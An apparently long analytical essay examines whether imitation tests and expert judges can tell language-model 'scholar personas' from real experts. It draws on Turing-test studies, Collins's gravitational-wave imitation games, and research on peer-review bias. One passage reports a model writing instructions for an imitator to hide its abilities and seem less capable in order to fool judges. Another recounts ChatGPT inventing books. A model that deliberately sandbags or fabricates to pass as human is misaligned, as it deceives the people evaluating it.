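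The other objection is that the model won by superficial tricks of vocabulary and grammar. Jones and Bergen accept part of this, since interrogators' most common reasons concerned linguistic style. But they argue that tricks cannot fully explain the result, because in a three-player game the machine has to seem more human than the actual person at least half the time. They are right that slang alone would not save a witness that couldn't follow the conversation. Once a witness is fairly fluent, though, a superficial cue can decide the game if judges give it enough weight. Jones and Bergen partly concede this when they suggest that the human witnesses might have equalled the machine if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

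In the Finnish test, a superficial cue misled judges. Segersven and Henttonen grouped the judges' verdicts by the kind of evidence they used. Judges who relied on language were wrong more often than right, scoring −0.35 on a scale where guessing gives zero. Those who looked for signs of a personal life scored 0.14, and those who probed for known weaknesses of language models scored 0.29. In earlier studies with human imitators, language had consistently been the most accurate guide. An outsider usually makes mistakes in how a group speaks, but a language model is unlikely to, so judges who had learned to spot human imitators were badly prepared for this test.

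The researchers in Finland described the experiment to ChatGPT 5.2 and had it propose the instructions for a convincing imitator, rather than writing the persona themselves. According to UC San Diego, Bergen had thought that models could appear humanlike but were less able to work out what that would take. ChatGPT 5.2 seems to have worked it out. Its instructions in effect told the model to hide its own abilities. They said that the aim was "not to appear intelligent or helpful", and they allowed the imitator to forget details, answer evasively and be inconsistent.

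A persona can also lead judges to excuse a machine's failures. Temtsin and colleagues recall the chatbot Eugene Goostman. In 2014, organisers at the University of Reading announced that it had passed the Turing test. Its developers presented it as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which may have made judges more tolerant of its English. PARRY probably benefited in the same way. In the transcript that Colby and Hilf printed, the interviewer asks PARRY how it likes the hospital, and it replies that it doesn't communicate much with others. The reply doesn't answer the question, but it sounds in character for a suspicious patient.

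Weizenbaum thought PARRY's success showed very little. In a 1974 letter to the *Communications of the ACM*, he argued that by the same standard an electric typewriter would be a model of infantile autism, since it too doesn't reply to typed questions. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) had already written that his program could be made to seem more civilised, like the Eliza of *Pygmalion*, but he left the relation between appearance and reality to the playwright.

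The joke about the typewriter was aimed at Colby's ambition to explain paranoia. It also applies to tests of performance, even though nobody building a scholar persona needs to explain how a scholar's mind works. The typewriter matches the silent patient perfectly because the transcript contains nothing it could get wrong. A test of a scholar persona has the same defect if weak and strong scholars would give much the same answers to its questions.

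### From hard to distinguish to good

Schwitzgebel and colleagues tested resemblance because the quality of philosophy is difficult to measure. They assumed that how easily people can distinguish a machine's text from a leading philosopher's "can give an indication of the quality of the machine-generated text". On that assumption, they concluded that "the quality of the outputs was often very high indeed".

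Suppose that Dennett's answers are good, and that experts can recognise worse philosophy and use this ability when choosing which answer is his. They would then rule out a much worse answer. If they still can't pick out Dennett's answers, the machine's are at least not obviously worse.

Each part of that supposition is doubtful here. Dennett's answers were a few sentences long, and he later wanted to amend one of them, so an answer as good as these may not be as good as his considered work. A hundred words also leave little room to show quality. A philosopher's skill lies partly in building an argument over many pages and meeting objections to it, and the researchers acknowledge that their texts were too short for that. Most importantly, the judges were asked only which answer was Dennett's and how much each one sounded like him. Nobody rated the answers for truth, clarity or originality,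 so the study has no direct measure of quality to check the assumption against.

Quality and resemblance correspond poorly where they can be compared. The experts preferred an evasive answer on free will to Dennett's direct one, and eight of them chose an answer about chess computers that rebuts a claim nobody had made. The researchers warn that some outputs emulated Dennett's style but were far from anything he would endorse.

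Whether judges can tell the model from the scholar also depends on who the judges are. One of the two machine answers that experts found least like Dennett calls consciousness "one of the great unmeasured forces in the universe". Experts gave it 1.20 out of 5. Lay participants rated how much each answer resembled what a real human philosopher might say, and they gave this one 3.59, higher than their average of 3.11 for Dennett's own answers. A study with only lay judges would have found nothing wrong with it. A failure to discriminate shows only that these judges, with these texts and this much time, did not notice or did not use a difference. Better judges might have caught one, or there may have been none to catch.

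It is also unsafe to conclude that a persona has failed because judges pick it out. Turing expected judges to recognize a machine because it was too good at arithmetic, and in Jones and Bergen's games, a witness's ignorance of something was one of the more reliable reasons for judging it human. A persona of Hallam, the invented historian, could likewise write an excellent report and still be spotted because it used "scarcity" where she would use "dearth".

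So neither outcome of an imitation test measures competence. If Dennett had written "Chalmers" and "Fodor", the experts would probably have done worse on those two questions and the model would have looked more impressive, even though its answers would have been the same.

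## Can someone pass as an expert without being able to do the work?

In the mid-2000s the sociologist Harry Collins gave nine physicists two sets of answers about gravitational waves, which are faint ripples in space from events such as colliding stars. A specialist had written one set and Collins the other, and none of the nine picked out the specialist. Collins could not do the specialists' calculations or build their instruments, but he denied that he was faking. He thought he had real expertise, though narrower than theirs.

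Collins (2016), in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, uses "interactional expertise" for the ability to talk about a field as its experts do. He contrasts it with contributory expertise, the ability to do the field's work and add to it. Collins and his colleague Robert Evans, who developed the distinction, think that people with contributory expertise normally have interactional expertise too, because newcomers learn a craft largely by talking to those who practise it. Collins himself had only interactional expertise in gravitational-wave physics.

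### A sociologist among physicists

Collins began interviewing gravitational-wave physicists in 1972 for his doctorate. From the mid-1990s he went to nearly every conference they held, and by the end of the decade he was discussing technical problems with them over lunch.

*Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) prints part of an argument that Collins had in 2000 with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, an American project to build detectors four kilometres long. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already brought noise down to the level the big detectors needed, and that their extra length would supply the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had been using power recycling, a technique the big detectors would need to get enough light. It had not. Collins then asked whether there could be noise that depended on the configuration and did not appear on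 Barish's graph. "Of course," said Barish, though he thought such noise was a dull, hard engineering problem rather than a fundamental obstacle.

Knowing the vocabulary would not have been enough to come up with that question. It resembles the follow-up questions in Turing's oral examination, except that here the person without the training asked it. But Collins had not shown that any such noise existed, and he conceded that nothing in the project depended on what he thought.

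The idea also comes from an old dispute about artificial intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus held that computers could not be intelligent without bodies. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat answered with the case of Madeleine, a woman who was almost totally disabled from birth but spoke fluently. Collins concluded that a community needs its practices to develop a language, but that an individual can learn the language from talk alone. For example, the language of tennis would not exist if nobody played the game, but someone who has never held a racket might learn it from players.

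Collins and Evans tested this with blind people, who spend their lives hearing sighted people talk. Although they could not see, blind participants were far better at pretending to be sighted than sighted participants were at pretending to be blind, by 86% to 13%.

The strongest form of the claim is that someone with the fullest possible interactional expertise would be indistinguishable from a practitioner in any test of language alone. Collins and Evans call this a bold conjecture that may be wrong. If it is right, no such test can show that a person can do the work, because someone who could only talk about it would score just as well.

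### Seven questions and nine judges

For the first test, a gravitational-wave physicist wrote seven technical questions, under rules that banned mathematical ones, and emailed them through an intermediary to Collins and another physicist in the field. Nine more specialists then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set came from Collins. Seven said they could not tell which set was his, and two picked the wrong one.

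This result is weaker than it is sometimes made to sound. Most of the judges declined to choose, and the two who did choose were both wrong, which could easily be luck. We don't know whether the others would have done better than chance if they had been required to choose. One popular retelling, *faking versus making*, is wrong that all but one of the judges identified Collins as the physicist.

Collins and Evans also acknowledge that the organisers had to edit out obvious signs of style, and that nobody asked personal questions, such as who had supervised the answerer's doctorate, so the judges had to concentrate on substance. This made it easier for Collins to pass as an expert, but it also made the exercise a better test of knowledge than most, because it removed some of the cues that let judges in other studies reach a verdict without considering whether the answers were good.

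The physicist Alan Sokal was impressed but had a reservation. Collins, in *Actor's and Analysts' Categories in the Social Analysis of Science*, quotes his comment that more ambitious research on how culture shapes science would need knowledge "virtually, if not fully, at the level of researchers in the field". Collins replied that he had been doing his kind of sociology without it. Both may be right, because how much physics sociologists need depends on what they are trying to explain.

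### The 2015 test

By 2015 Collins was going to about one meeting a year, and he suspected his expertise had faded. Collins (2017) describes a second, much better test in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*. A physics professor at Cardiff set eight new questions. One was how ten times more laser power would change a detector's sensitivity at different frequencies. Another was whether two overlapping signals, from pairs of stars that merged one second apart, could be separated.

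Nine people answered: Collins, three gravitational-wave specialists, three astronomers or astrophysicists from the specialists' department, and two social scientists who knew Collins's research. Collins had their 72 answers shuffled individually so that a good first answer could not influence how markers judged the same person's next one. Markers gave each answer 4 points if its writer seemed to know gravitational-wave physics, 3 if it showed understanding, 2 if it was unconvincing and 1 if the writer did not know the subject. Totals could range from 8 to 32.

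Four specialists who had not answered the questions marked the answers, as did two pairs of social scientists and Collins himself. He later added two physicists from a university where gravitational waves were not a central concern. The table gives the average total for each group of answerers.

| Markers | Specialists | Collins | Other physicists | Social scientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four specialists | 27 | 25 | 19 | 17 |
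| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 27 | 27 | 23 | 20 |
| Two other social scientists | 19 | 20 | 17 | 19 |
| Collins | 23 | 28 | 13 | 11 |
| One outside physicist | 25 | 19 | 18 | 18 |
| Another outside physicist | 19 | 17 | 18 | 19 |

The specialists' row is the strongest evidence for interactional expertise in either test. These markers gave Collins 25, close to the 27 they gave practising specialists and well above the 19 they gave physicists outside the specialty. A total of 19 is about 2.4 points an answer, not far above "unconvincing", though these physicists were not ignorant of the subject. The one who did best had learned about it from seminars, popular articles, and papers read for peer-review and policy committees.

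The rows further down show how much the scores depend on who marks the answers. The two ordinary social scientists gave everyone between 17 and 20, and put Collins a point above the real specialists. If they had been the only panel, the social scientists who answered would have looked as expert as the physicists. Collins remarks that recognising a right answer is nearly as good a sign of understanding as giving one. Answers of known quality can therefore also test the judges, and a panel that can't tell specialists from social scientists shouldn't certify anyone.

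One of the outside physicists gave the specialists 25 and Collins only 19. No other marker put Collins so far below them, and he was puzzled and wondered whether style was responsible. Perhaps he did not write like a physicist, and a marker who could not fully judge the content noticed. Chance is as good an explanation, because this was only one marker, and the same marker gave 18 to the astronomers and astrophysicists, who presumably did write like physicists.

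The numbers are small throughout. Collins reports averages for the specialists but no individual totals, so we cannot tell whether a two-point gap is larger than the usual difference between specialists.

### An answer ten years out of date

Collins gave his own answers 28 and the specialists' answers 23. He had written his four months earlier and recognised only two of them, but people tend to agree with what they have written even when they don't remember writing it. When he went back over the answers he had marked down, he was convinced that on one question he was right and the physicists were wrong.

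The question was which sources of noise the designers of the Einstein Telescope, a proposed detector, would reduce by cooling it and putting it underground. Collins thought the main reason for going underground was gravity gradients, which are small changes in the gravitational pull on a detector's mirrors as nearby matter moves. He was thinking of wind changing the density of the air, which a fairly shallow tunnel would deal with. After many inquiries, he found that physicists had held this view a decade earlier but had since changed their minds, because the effect of the air turned out to be small. The serious problem was tiny ripples in the ground from seismic noise, and escaping those would take a much deeper tunnel.

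A detector built on his advice would have been at the wrong depth, but nobody could have discovered this mistake from his total score. Even the lowest possible mark on that question would have cost him only three points out of 32. A reader looking for hesitation or misused terms would have missed it too, because his account was coherent and had once been correct.

A scholar persona could go wrong in the same way. A file distilled from papers a physicist wrote around 2000 would probably contain the old account of gravity gradients, and the persona might repeat it even if the base model could give the correct one.

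Collins thought he could repair such gaps with a short conversation. He was more bothered by losing track of whom to take seriously. When the first detection of gravitational waves prompted a rush of emails in September 2015, he saved messages from 45 people and roughly knew 20 of them. He estimates that he would have known 40 a few years earlier.

### How much scholarly work is talk?

Collins argues that scientists do much of their own work by talking, so interactional expertise should not be dismissed as second-best. Peer reviewers have rarely practised the exact techniques they judge, and managers of large projects choose between technologies without working on them day to day. He sat in on high-level meetings at the US National Science Foundation, where the members did no experiments or calculations and at most reported the results of other people's.

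This is the best argument for taking scholar personas seriously. Deng and Liu set their bots tasks such as refereeing, supervising and debating, which consist largely of talking about other people's work. If specialists marked a persona blind on matters of substance and rated it close to their colleagues, it might be useful for such tasks even if it could never write a paper worth publishing. Such a rating would reflect more than surface style, because the astronomers in 2015 could write like scientists and still scored 19.

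In *Spot the physicist*, a Physics World review of Collins and Evans's book *Rethinking Expertise*, a physicist objects that a single mathematical problem would separate a sociologist from a physicist, and that the test's rules prevent this by banning mathematics. Collins and Evans had defended the ban by saying that many physicists hardly use mathematics, so the reviewer asked an experimental gravitational-wave physicist, who told him that mathematics was central to the job. The reviewer thinks that a physicist from another field would referee a gravitational-wave paper better than a sociologist who could pass the test, because the physicist would have experience with data and instruments. He also criticises Collins and Evans for generalising from one case study.

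The complaint about mathematics is fair, since a test that leaves out a central part of the work can't show that someone can do the work. The later results on refereeing are mixed. Physicists from a neighbouring field did much worse than Collins at explaining gravitational-wave physics, so general training in physics evidently doesn't give someone the specialists' understanding. But refereeing is a different task from explaining, and nobody gave Collins and the astronomers the same flawed manuscript to review. An astronomer might well have spotted a bad analysis that Collins would have missed.

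The astronomer who had read papers for review committees is a difficult case for both sides. Some peer reviewers seem to have rather little interactional expertise, so either committees need less of it than Collins thinks, or they make worse decisions than they realise.

Talking and doing are harder to separate in the humanities. A philosopher who raises a new and sound objection in conversation has done some philosophy, whereas a sociologist who explains an experiment has not performed it. A persona of a philosopher could therefore contribute by talking, if what it said was new and right. Hallam, the invented historian, is closer to the physicists, because the work requires someone to read the account books.

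Other critics think the concept covers too much. *On interactional expertise* objects that Collins treats activists, sociologists, critics, journalists and some science administrators as equals in knowledge. Collins and Evans have since resisted others' attempts to loosen the definition, and warn against an "interactional expertise lite" that people could claim without independent evidence. They suggest asking how long a person has spent talking with the specialists, and whether the person knows, without being told, which publications the specialists find credible.

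### Has a language model learned the talk?

A language model has no interactional expertise if that expertise is measured by time spent among specialists. Collins and Thorne (2026) argue in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* that this matters because scientists form their early judgements about new work mostly by talking in small groups, which no model attends. As an example, they describe a paper attacking the standard design of gravitational-wave detectors, which Collins had sent to several physicists. One admitted, "This man knows how to write a scientific paper," but the physicists ignored it because they had not heard of the journal or the author and recognised a familiar kind of crank argument against relativity.

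A persona that judged such a paper by its polish would be badly misled. But journals' reputations, authors' records and citation habits leave traces in print, and Collins and Thorne concede that a model might arrive at similar criteria from written sources. They also say, correctly, that a model placed among the physicists would, like Collins, lack an apprenticeship in physics as a whole, but Collins scored 25 without one. Whether reading can replace listening should be tested, and the 2015 questions would have been a good place to start.

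The existing tests are less direct. Segersven and Arminen (2025), in *Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?*, ran a Turing test on rock climbing. According to Segersven and Henttonen, the model was fluent in climbers' slang and facts but talked unconvincingly about fear and the discipline of training. A climber would notice this quickly, but it is less damaging for a scholar persona, which seldom has to describe fear.

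Collins and Thorne posed a version of a familiar puzzle that nobody had written about, set after an apocalypse. In the usual version, a game-show contestant chooses one of three boxes, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant should switch to improve the odds of winning a car. In April 2025 all 20 models recommended switching, while the ten people whose answers they kept all considered that a survivor might prefer the goat. They conclude that models repeat settled written answers and do poorly on new questions. But they had discarded four human replies, including a bare "yes" that agreed with the models, and they expected later models to answer the puzzle well once people had discussed it online.

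Collins's earlier worry depends less on any particular model. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) grants that language models have come closer to human socialisation than any previous AI, but argues that their fluency makes an occasional serious mistake more dangerous because readers find it harder to resist. He had asked ChatGPT who he was and received a convincing list of six books. One had the wrong title and date, one did not seem to exist, and two were altered versions of other authors' titles. Collins could see the errors at once because he knew which books he had written.

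## Do judges who know the scholar make the test stricter or easier to pass?

Judges who know a scholar well can notice when a persona says something the scholar never would, as Collins noticed the books that ChatGPT had invented for him. But a judge who knows Hallam's work well may also recognise her in a report without her name on it, and mark the report partly on her reputation. So familiarity probably makes it harder for a persona to pass as the scholar, but easier for it to get high marks if the scholar is admired.

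### Friends and strangers

In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed the same answers to a volunteer's friends and to strangers. They built five simulations of the volunteer from about ten years of the volunteer's private messages. The test had 60 questions, half small talk and half about opinions and preferences. For each question, judges ranked the real answer and the five simulated ones by how likely the volunteer was to have written them. Seven judges had been the volunteer's friends for at least three years, and five were strangers who had read a short profile.

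The strangers preferred one of the simulations to the real answers. This simulation was an ordinary model that could look up old messages but had no further training on them. The friends ranked the real answers first most often, and simulations without further training did worst with them. One question asked whether the volunteer was more drawn to big cities or to the slower pace of small ones. The volunteer chose big cities. The model without further training leaned towards big cities but sometimes wanted the quiet of a small town, and its answer had the worst average rank of the five simulations. This answer is plausible for somebody, and a stranger with a one-page profile has little reason to doubt it.

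The reported p-values are tiny, but with so few judges they must come from counting each judge's many rankings as separate evidence. The study had only one volunteer and twelve judges, and another volunteer's friends might be less observant.

*IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) used only judges who knew the person being imitated. The 114 participants exchanged messages for three minutes with either someone they knew or a model imitating that person, then said which it was. The best system, a small model trained on the person's messages and given a store of memories extracted from them, was taken for the real person in 44% of conversations. The best system that relied on instructions and a sample chat was taken for the real person in 25%. Participants recognised the real person as real in only 71% of conversations.

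Participants who texted the person more often were better at spotting the imitation, but how close they were to the person did not predict success. Even siblings and friends struggled if they seldom exchanged texts with the person. If the same holds for scholars, an editor who has handled twenty of Hallam's referee reports would be better at judging a persona's report than an old friend who has only heard her talk. But the most reliable way to catch the models was to ask about current events or where the person was just then, and judges who only read a finished report can't ask such questions.

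Neither of these tests included a human imitator. Wellyanto and colleagues added one in the Personal Imitation Game, in which an interrogator chats for up to ten minutes with two people under aliases, a friend behaving naturally and a mutual friend imitating the first. They discuss a set problem, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, and the rules forbid personal questions that would immediately identify the imitator.

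In ten groups of three friends, interrogators picked the right person in 17 of 30 games, or 57%, which is not distinguishable from chance. Everyone had said they knew the others well, but in this game familiarity helps the imitator as well as the interrogator. Interrogators were wrong in all three games in the group with the closest relationships and right in all three in each of the next two closest groups, but with so few games per group this could easily be luck.

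Most groups relied on word choice, habits such as typos and emojis, and how diligent or sociable the person seemed. They rarely mentioned values or preferences. If colleagues judge a scholar persona in the same way, they will mostly assess its voice, even though they know the scholar well enough to assess much more.

### What seven games out of ten can show

Wellyanto and colleagues then built a system to imitate their lead author, using an archive of 434,085 messages, a personality test and a 2,400-word autobiography. It played against 20 of his friends, who did not know a machine was taking part. In ten games the author was absent, and interrogators had to choose between the system and a friend imitating him. They chose the system as the real author seven times. In 20 other games the system played against the author, and interrogators chose the author 13 times.

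The system's seven wins in ten games could be chance, since a fair coin lands heads at least seven times in ten tosses about 17% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from 40% to 89%, so the system might lose to the author's friends more often than not, or it might nearly always beat them. If its true win rate were 70%, a test would need about 50 games to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that rate from a coin toss. The interval for 13 out of 20 is also wide, from 43% to 82%, so the system may be nearly as convincing as the author or much less so.

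Wellyanto and colleagues say all this and present the figures only as suggestive. They add that the author was answering two chats at once in the 20 games, which may have made him write less like himself. Even a reliable 70% against his friends would have shown only that the system imitates him better than they do, and most people have never practised imitating a friend in writing.

The interviews afterwards are more informative than the scores. Some friends noticed that the system overdid the author's habits. It used too many emojis, opened three messages with the same greeting, and used his victory cry near the start of a conversation, though he usually saves it for the end. One interrogator called the other player incompetent and got no reaction, although the real author "would've pushed back".

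The missing reaction is the kind of error that matters most in a scholar persona. Someone who has only read about Hallam might be satisfied when the persona asks who kept the book. A colleague who has sat on committees with her would expect her to reject the paper if the answer was unsatisfactory. But familiarity doesn't guarantee that a judge will notice such an error. The Dennett experts preferred typical-sounding answers to his own. Five of the seven interrogators who chose the system over the author said they had relied on style.

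### When judges recognise a famous name

A scholar's friends and colleagues also have opinions about how good the scholar is. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) measured how much an author's name can affect the assessment of a manuscript in *Nobel and novice*. They used a real finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate with about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher with 42. A journal editor invited more than 3,300 researchers to review it. In the main comparison, the invitation named no author, so the name could not affect who agreed to take part. The manuscript then carried Smith's name, Inoua's name or neither.

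| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision or accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vernon Smith | 102 | 23% | 19% | 59% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 28% | 24% |
| Sabiou Inoua | 101 | 65% | 25% | 10% |

Reviewers who saw Smith's name on the paper were also more likely to agree that the information was new and that the data supported the conclusions, although everyone had read the same paper.

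Huber and colleagues could not test why reviewers favoured Smith, but they think the most plausible explanation is a halo effect, in which reviewers who knew his earlier work assumed that this paper was good too. They add that Inoua is dark-skinned and Smith light-skinned, so prejudice about skin colour may explain part of the gap between them. The study used one paper in one field, and the reviewers knew that they were taking part in a study of peer review.

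That assumption has some basis in ordinary peer review. Smith did help write the paper, and his record is some evidence about the parts that a reviewer cannot check. The same reasoning fails when a judge trusts a persona's report because it sounds like Hallam. She earned her reputation by reading account books for thirty years, and the persona has read none.

Fame does not always help an author. Huber and colleagues report that David Card and Stefano DellaVigna studied four economics journals and concluded that referees and editors set a higher bar for more prolific authors. Judges who realise that a machine is imitating Hallam may also mark it down for that. So if a panel recognises her, her reputation may raise or lower its marks, and nobody can say by how much. Deng and Liu's assessors may have been in this position.

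### How often reviewers see through anonymity

Hiding a scholar's name blinds judges only if they can't guess it. *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review* (Le Goues, Brun and colleagues, 2017) examined 2,819 reviews from three computer science conferences that hid authors' names. The review forms invited reviewers to name an author if they thought they could. Depending on the conference, 10% to 26% of reviews named one correctly. Reviewers who called themselves experts guessed more often than those who called themselves knowledgeable, but their guesses were not significantly more accurate.

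Reviewers recognise authors more often in some fields. In *The role of author identities in peer review*, Shah (2023) asked reviewers at a theoretical computer science conference, as they submitted their reviews, whether they knew who had written the paper. In the 451 reviews he analysed for later changes, 24% of reviewers said they knew and another 19% had a reasonable guess. *Peer review practices by medical imaging journals* cites a survey at a neuroradiology journal in which reviewers identified the authors correctly in 90.3% of cases, often because the authors had cited themselves.

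A scholar persona is likely to be closer to the neuroradiology figure. Authors who want to stay anonymous can remove their self-citations, whereas a persona's makers include the scholar's habits on purpose. Well-known scholars are also easier to identify. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) cites earlier software that could identify who wrote an anonymous paper 40–50% of the time, and 80% of the time if the author had at least 100 earlier publications.

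Rewriting the persona's report in neutral prose would remove some of the clues, but perhaps not enough. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave language models only a paper's title and abstract and asked which of five researchers in the same area had written it. The best model was right 42% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Gloire and Mitra attribute this to the way researchers choose and frame problems. So a judge who doesn't recognise Hallam could still identify her by pasting the report into a chatbot.

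Twenty human researchers did the same task for five papers each and were right only 11% of the time, which is oddly low because they would have done better by picking names at random. Prominent names may have misled them, or the scoring may have counted ties against them. The researchers had no special connection with the candidates, so we can't infer much from their result about judges who have read someone for years.

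### Asking the judges who wrote it

Since nobody can know beforehand whether the judges will recognise the scholar, the organisers should ask them after they have given their marks. Medical researchers sometimes put a similar question to patients, to see whether they can tell a real treatment from a sham one, and summarise the answers in a blinding index. A common version, the Bang index, is the same score that Segersven and Henttonen used for their Finnish judges:

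(correct guesses − incorrect guesses) / all answers, including "don't know".

The Bang index runs from −1 to 1, and guesswork gives about 0. Researchers calculate it separately for each group, which can be misleading when people favour one answer regardless of what they received. Petroff, Bacak and colleagues give the example of an acupuncture trial in *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* (2024). Of 44 patients who had real acupuncture, 33 thought it was real, and so did 36 of the 45 who had the sham version. The patients plainly couldn't tell the difference, yet the index is 0.50 for the real group and −0.60 for the sham group, which looks like a serious failure of blinding.

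Petroff and colleagues propose a simpler index, pA − pB, where pA is the share of group A who guess "A" and pB is the share of group B who also guess "A". For the acupuncture trial, the index is 0.75 − 0.80 = −0.05, close to the ideal value of zero.

Suppose 20 historians mark the Hallam persona's report, 20 others mark a human historian's report, and each historian then answers two questions about the report they marked.

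| Judges' answers | Persona's report | Human's report | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A machine wrote it" | 14 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 0.70 − 0.65 = 0.05 |
| "It sounds like Hallam" | 12 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55 |

Both columns show that historians on this panel suspected almost everything of being machine-written, so the score of (14 − 6) / 20, or 0.40, on the Bang index for judges of the persona's report is weak evidence that they detected the machine. The panel had little idea which report was machine-written, though with so few judges the 95% interval for the difference still runs from about −0.23 to 0.32.

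The index for Hallam's name is much higher. A panel can be almost completely blind to the machine and still recognise the scholar, so a panel asked only whether a machine wrote the text will look properly blinded when it is not. Her reputation could also raise the marks most in this case, because judges who don't suspect a machine may believe they are reading Hallam herself.

Petroff and colleagues advise against offering "don't know" as an answer, because how often people choose it depends heavily on who is asking. In a heart trial that some of them run, 29% of patients at one site gave that answer, compared with 72% at another. Judges who don't know can guess, and their guesses should cancel out when the two groups are compared.

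The best time to ask judges who they think wrote the report is straight after they submit their marks, before they talk to one another. Asking earlier could draw their attention from the report to its author. But by the time the marks are in, a judge who liked the report may assume that someone eminent wrote it. At one of the conferences that Le Goues and colleagues studied, the organisers accepted 7% of papers for which no reviewer had guessed an author, 22% of those with a correct guess and 25% of those for which every guess was wrong. A wrong guess can't have revealed the real author's reputation. Le Goues and colleagues suggest that reviewers were more likely to associate good work with researchers they knew. Stronger papers may also have had more reviewers, and so more chances of a guess.

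For the same reason, a high blinding index shows that judges recognised Hallam, but not that recognising her led them to give higher marks. It helps to ask judges how they recognised her. A judge who points to the question about who kept the book has recognised a habit, while one who says that only Hallam could have written something so good has inferred her identity from the quality.

Organisers should also keep the marks that judges gave before they learned any names, because these are safer to use than later ones. At Shah's conference, reviewers could revise their reviews after submitting them and seeing the authors' names. Only 7% changed the overall score, but the others may simply not have bothered.

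### Different judges for fidelity and quality

People who know Hallam's work are the right judges of whether a persona resembles her. They can know whom the persona imitates, as long as they don't know which report is hers. The organisers should ask them about her decisions as well as her style, for instance whether she would reject this manuscript and on what grounds. A general score for how much a report sounds like her would be less useful, partly because such scores were unstable in Kassis's experiments.

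The better judges of quality are historians who know the evidence on early modern prices but have never read Hallam closely. They can tell whether fixed prices undermine the argument, and they have less reason to trust a report because it reminds them of her. They will sometimes admire a judgement that she would never have made, but that doesn't matter if the judgement is sound.

A small field may have no qualified judges who don't already know the scholar's work. Anyone qualified to assess work in critical heritage studies has probably read its leading figures, including the two whom Deng and Liu imitated. Organisers could look in neighbouring fields, but a judge from outside may fail to recognise the specialists' expertise, as one of the outside physicists did in Collins's second test.

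If the panel has to include people who know Hallam, the organisers can compare the marks given by judges who named her with those given by judges who didn't. They shouldn't just discard the judges who named her, who may be the best-read people on the panel and the most likely to notice a mistake. A gap between the groups would be a reason for caution, although it could come from Hallam's reputation or from those judges' greater knowledge of the subject.

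## How far does style move expert ratings of quality?

A historian who has never read Hallam may still rate a report higher because it is well written, though not because it sounds like her. To measure this effect, researchers would have to change a text's wording while keeping its content fixed, then compare the ratings of its quality. Very few have done this with expert judges, so most of the evidence comes from related experiments, the best known of which is a hoax.

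### The lecture by Dr. Fox

In an experiment that Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly published in 1973, an actor lectured to psychiatrists and psychologists at a training conference in California on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education". He knew nothing about the subject, but his hosts presented him as Dr. Myron L. Fox, an authority on the mathematics of human behaviour and a pupil of John von Neumann. According to the magazine Significance, the audience asked many questions, liked his answers and gave him high marks on a questionnaire. The researchers called it a case of "educational seduction".

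The hoax shows less than people often assume. The audience members had doctorates in psychiatry and psychology, so they were lay judges of game theory. Nobody gave an equally charming lecture with real content for comparison. Fox's invented credentials may also have raised his ratings, as Vernon Smith's name raised those of his manuscript.

It does show that a question session gives little protection when nobody present can judge the answers. Some of Deng and Liu's assessors wanted a question-and-answer segment in the lecture scripts, but this would test a bot only if someone in the room knew the subject well enough to notice a bad reply.

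A later experiment, described in the magazine Discover, varied the delivery and content of lectures independently. The researchers showed the lectures to 207 students, asked for ratings, and then gave the students a 26-question test. Students rated lectures with more content higher when the delivery was dull, but the amount of content did not affect their ratings when the delivery was engaging.

In this experiment, charm hid the difference between full and thin lectures, and a researcher cannot recover that difference by subtracting a constant from the ratings. Subtraction would work if charm simply added a point to every rating, because the fuller of two charming lectures would still be rated higher.

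But the students who watched engaging lectures also did better on the test. Holding an audience's attention is part of lecturing well, so judges have some reason to reward it. They have less reason to reward an engaging style in a referee report, because an editor mainly needs to know whether the criticisms are right.

### Raters who cannot check the answers

Fifty years later, a similar problem misled people building language models. Developers had trained small, freely available models on ChatGPT's answers, and some announced that their copies were nearly as good as the original. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) built such copies and tested them in two ways.

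Researchers asked about 70 crowd workers to compare ChatGPT's answers with those of small models trained to imitate ChatGPT, without saying which was which. The workers rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on standard tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the imitation models did no better than they had before that training, and sometimes did worse.

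One example shows how both results could be true. ChatGPT and a copy were asked how one machine-learning method improves on another, and each gave an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, while the researchers judged the copy's completely inaccurate. A crowd worker who didn't know the field could judge little besides the layout and the confident tone, which were much the same in both answers.

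The 70% figure includes ties. A worker who could not judge two answers might well have called them equal, so the figure partly measures how often people saw no difference. The researchers sensibly left out coding questions because crowd workers could not review them reliably, but many of the remaining questions probably had the same problem.

Training on ChatGPT's answers sometimes taught substance. When the researchers trained a copy only on answers to factual questions like those in one of the tests, its score on that test rose a lot. An imitator can therefore learn more than style if its training material covers the task. It is much less clear whether a scholar's books cover the task of refereeing another scholar's manuscript.

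In *Style Over Substance* (2025), Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models compare answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings overall than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes.

An obvious remedy is to ask judges to mark accuracy, clarity and so on separately. When Wu and Aji tried this, language models became considerably better at judging accuracy, but crowd workers did not improve significantly. A separate mark for accuracy cannot help judges who have no way of checking it. The reviewer who gave one of Deng and Liu's bots itemised marks for peer review was much better qualified than a crowd worker, but the items do not show what the reviewer checked.

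### How leaderboards adjust for style

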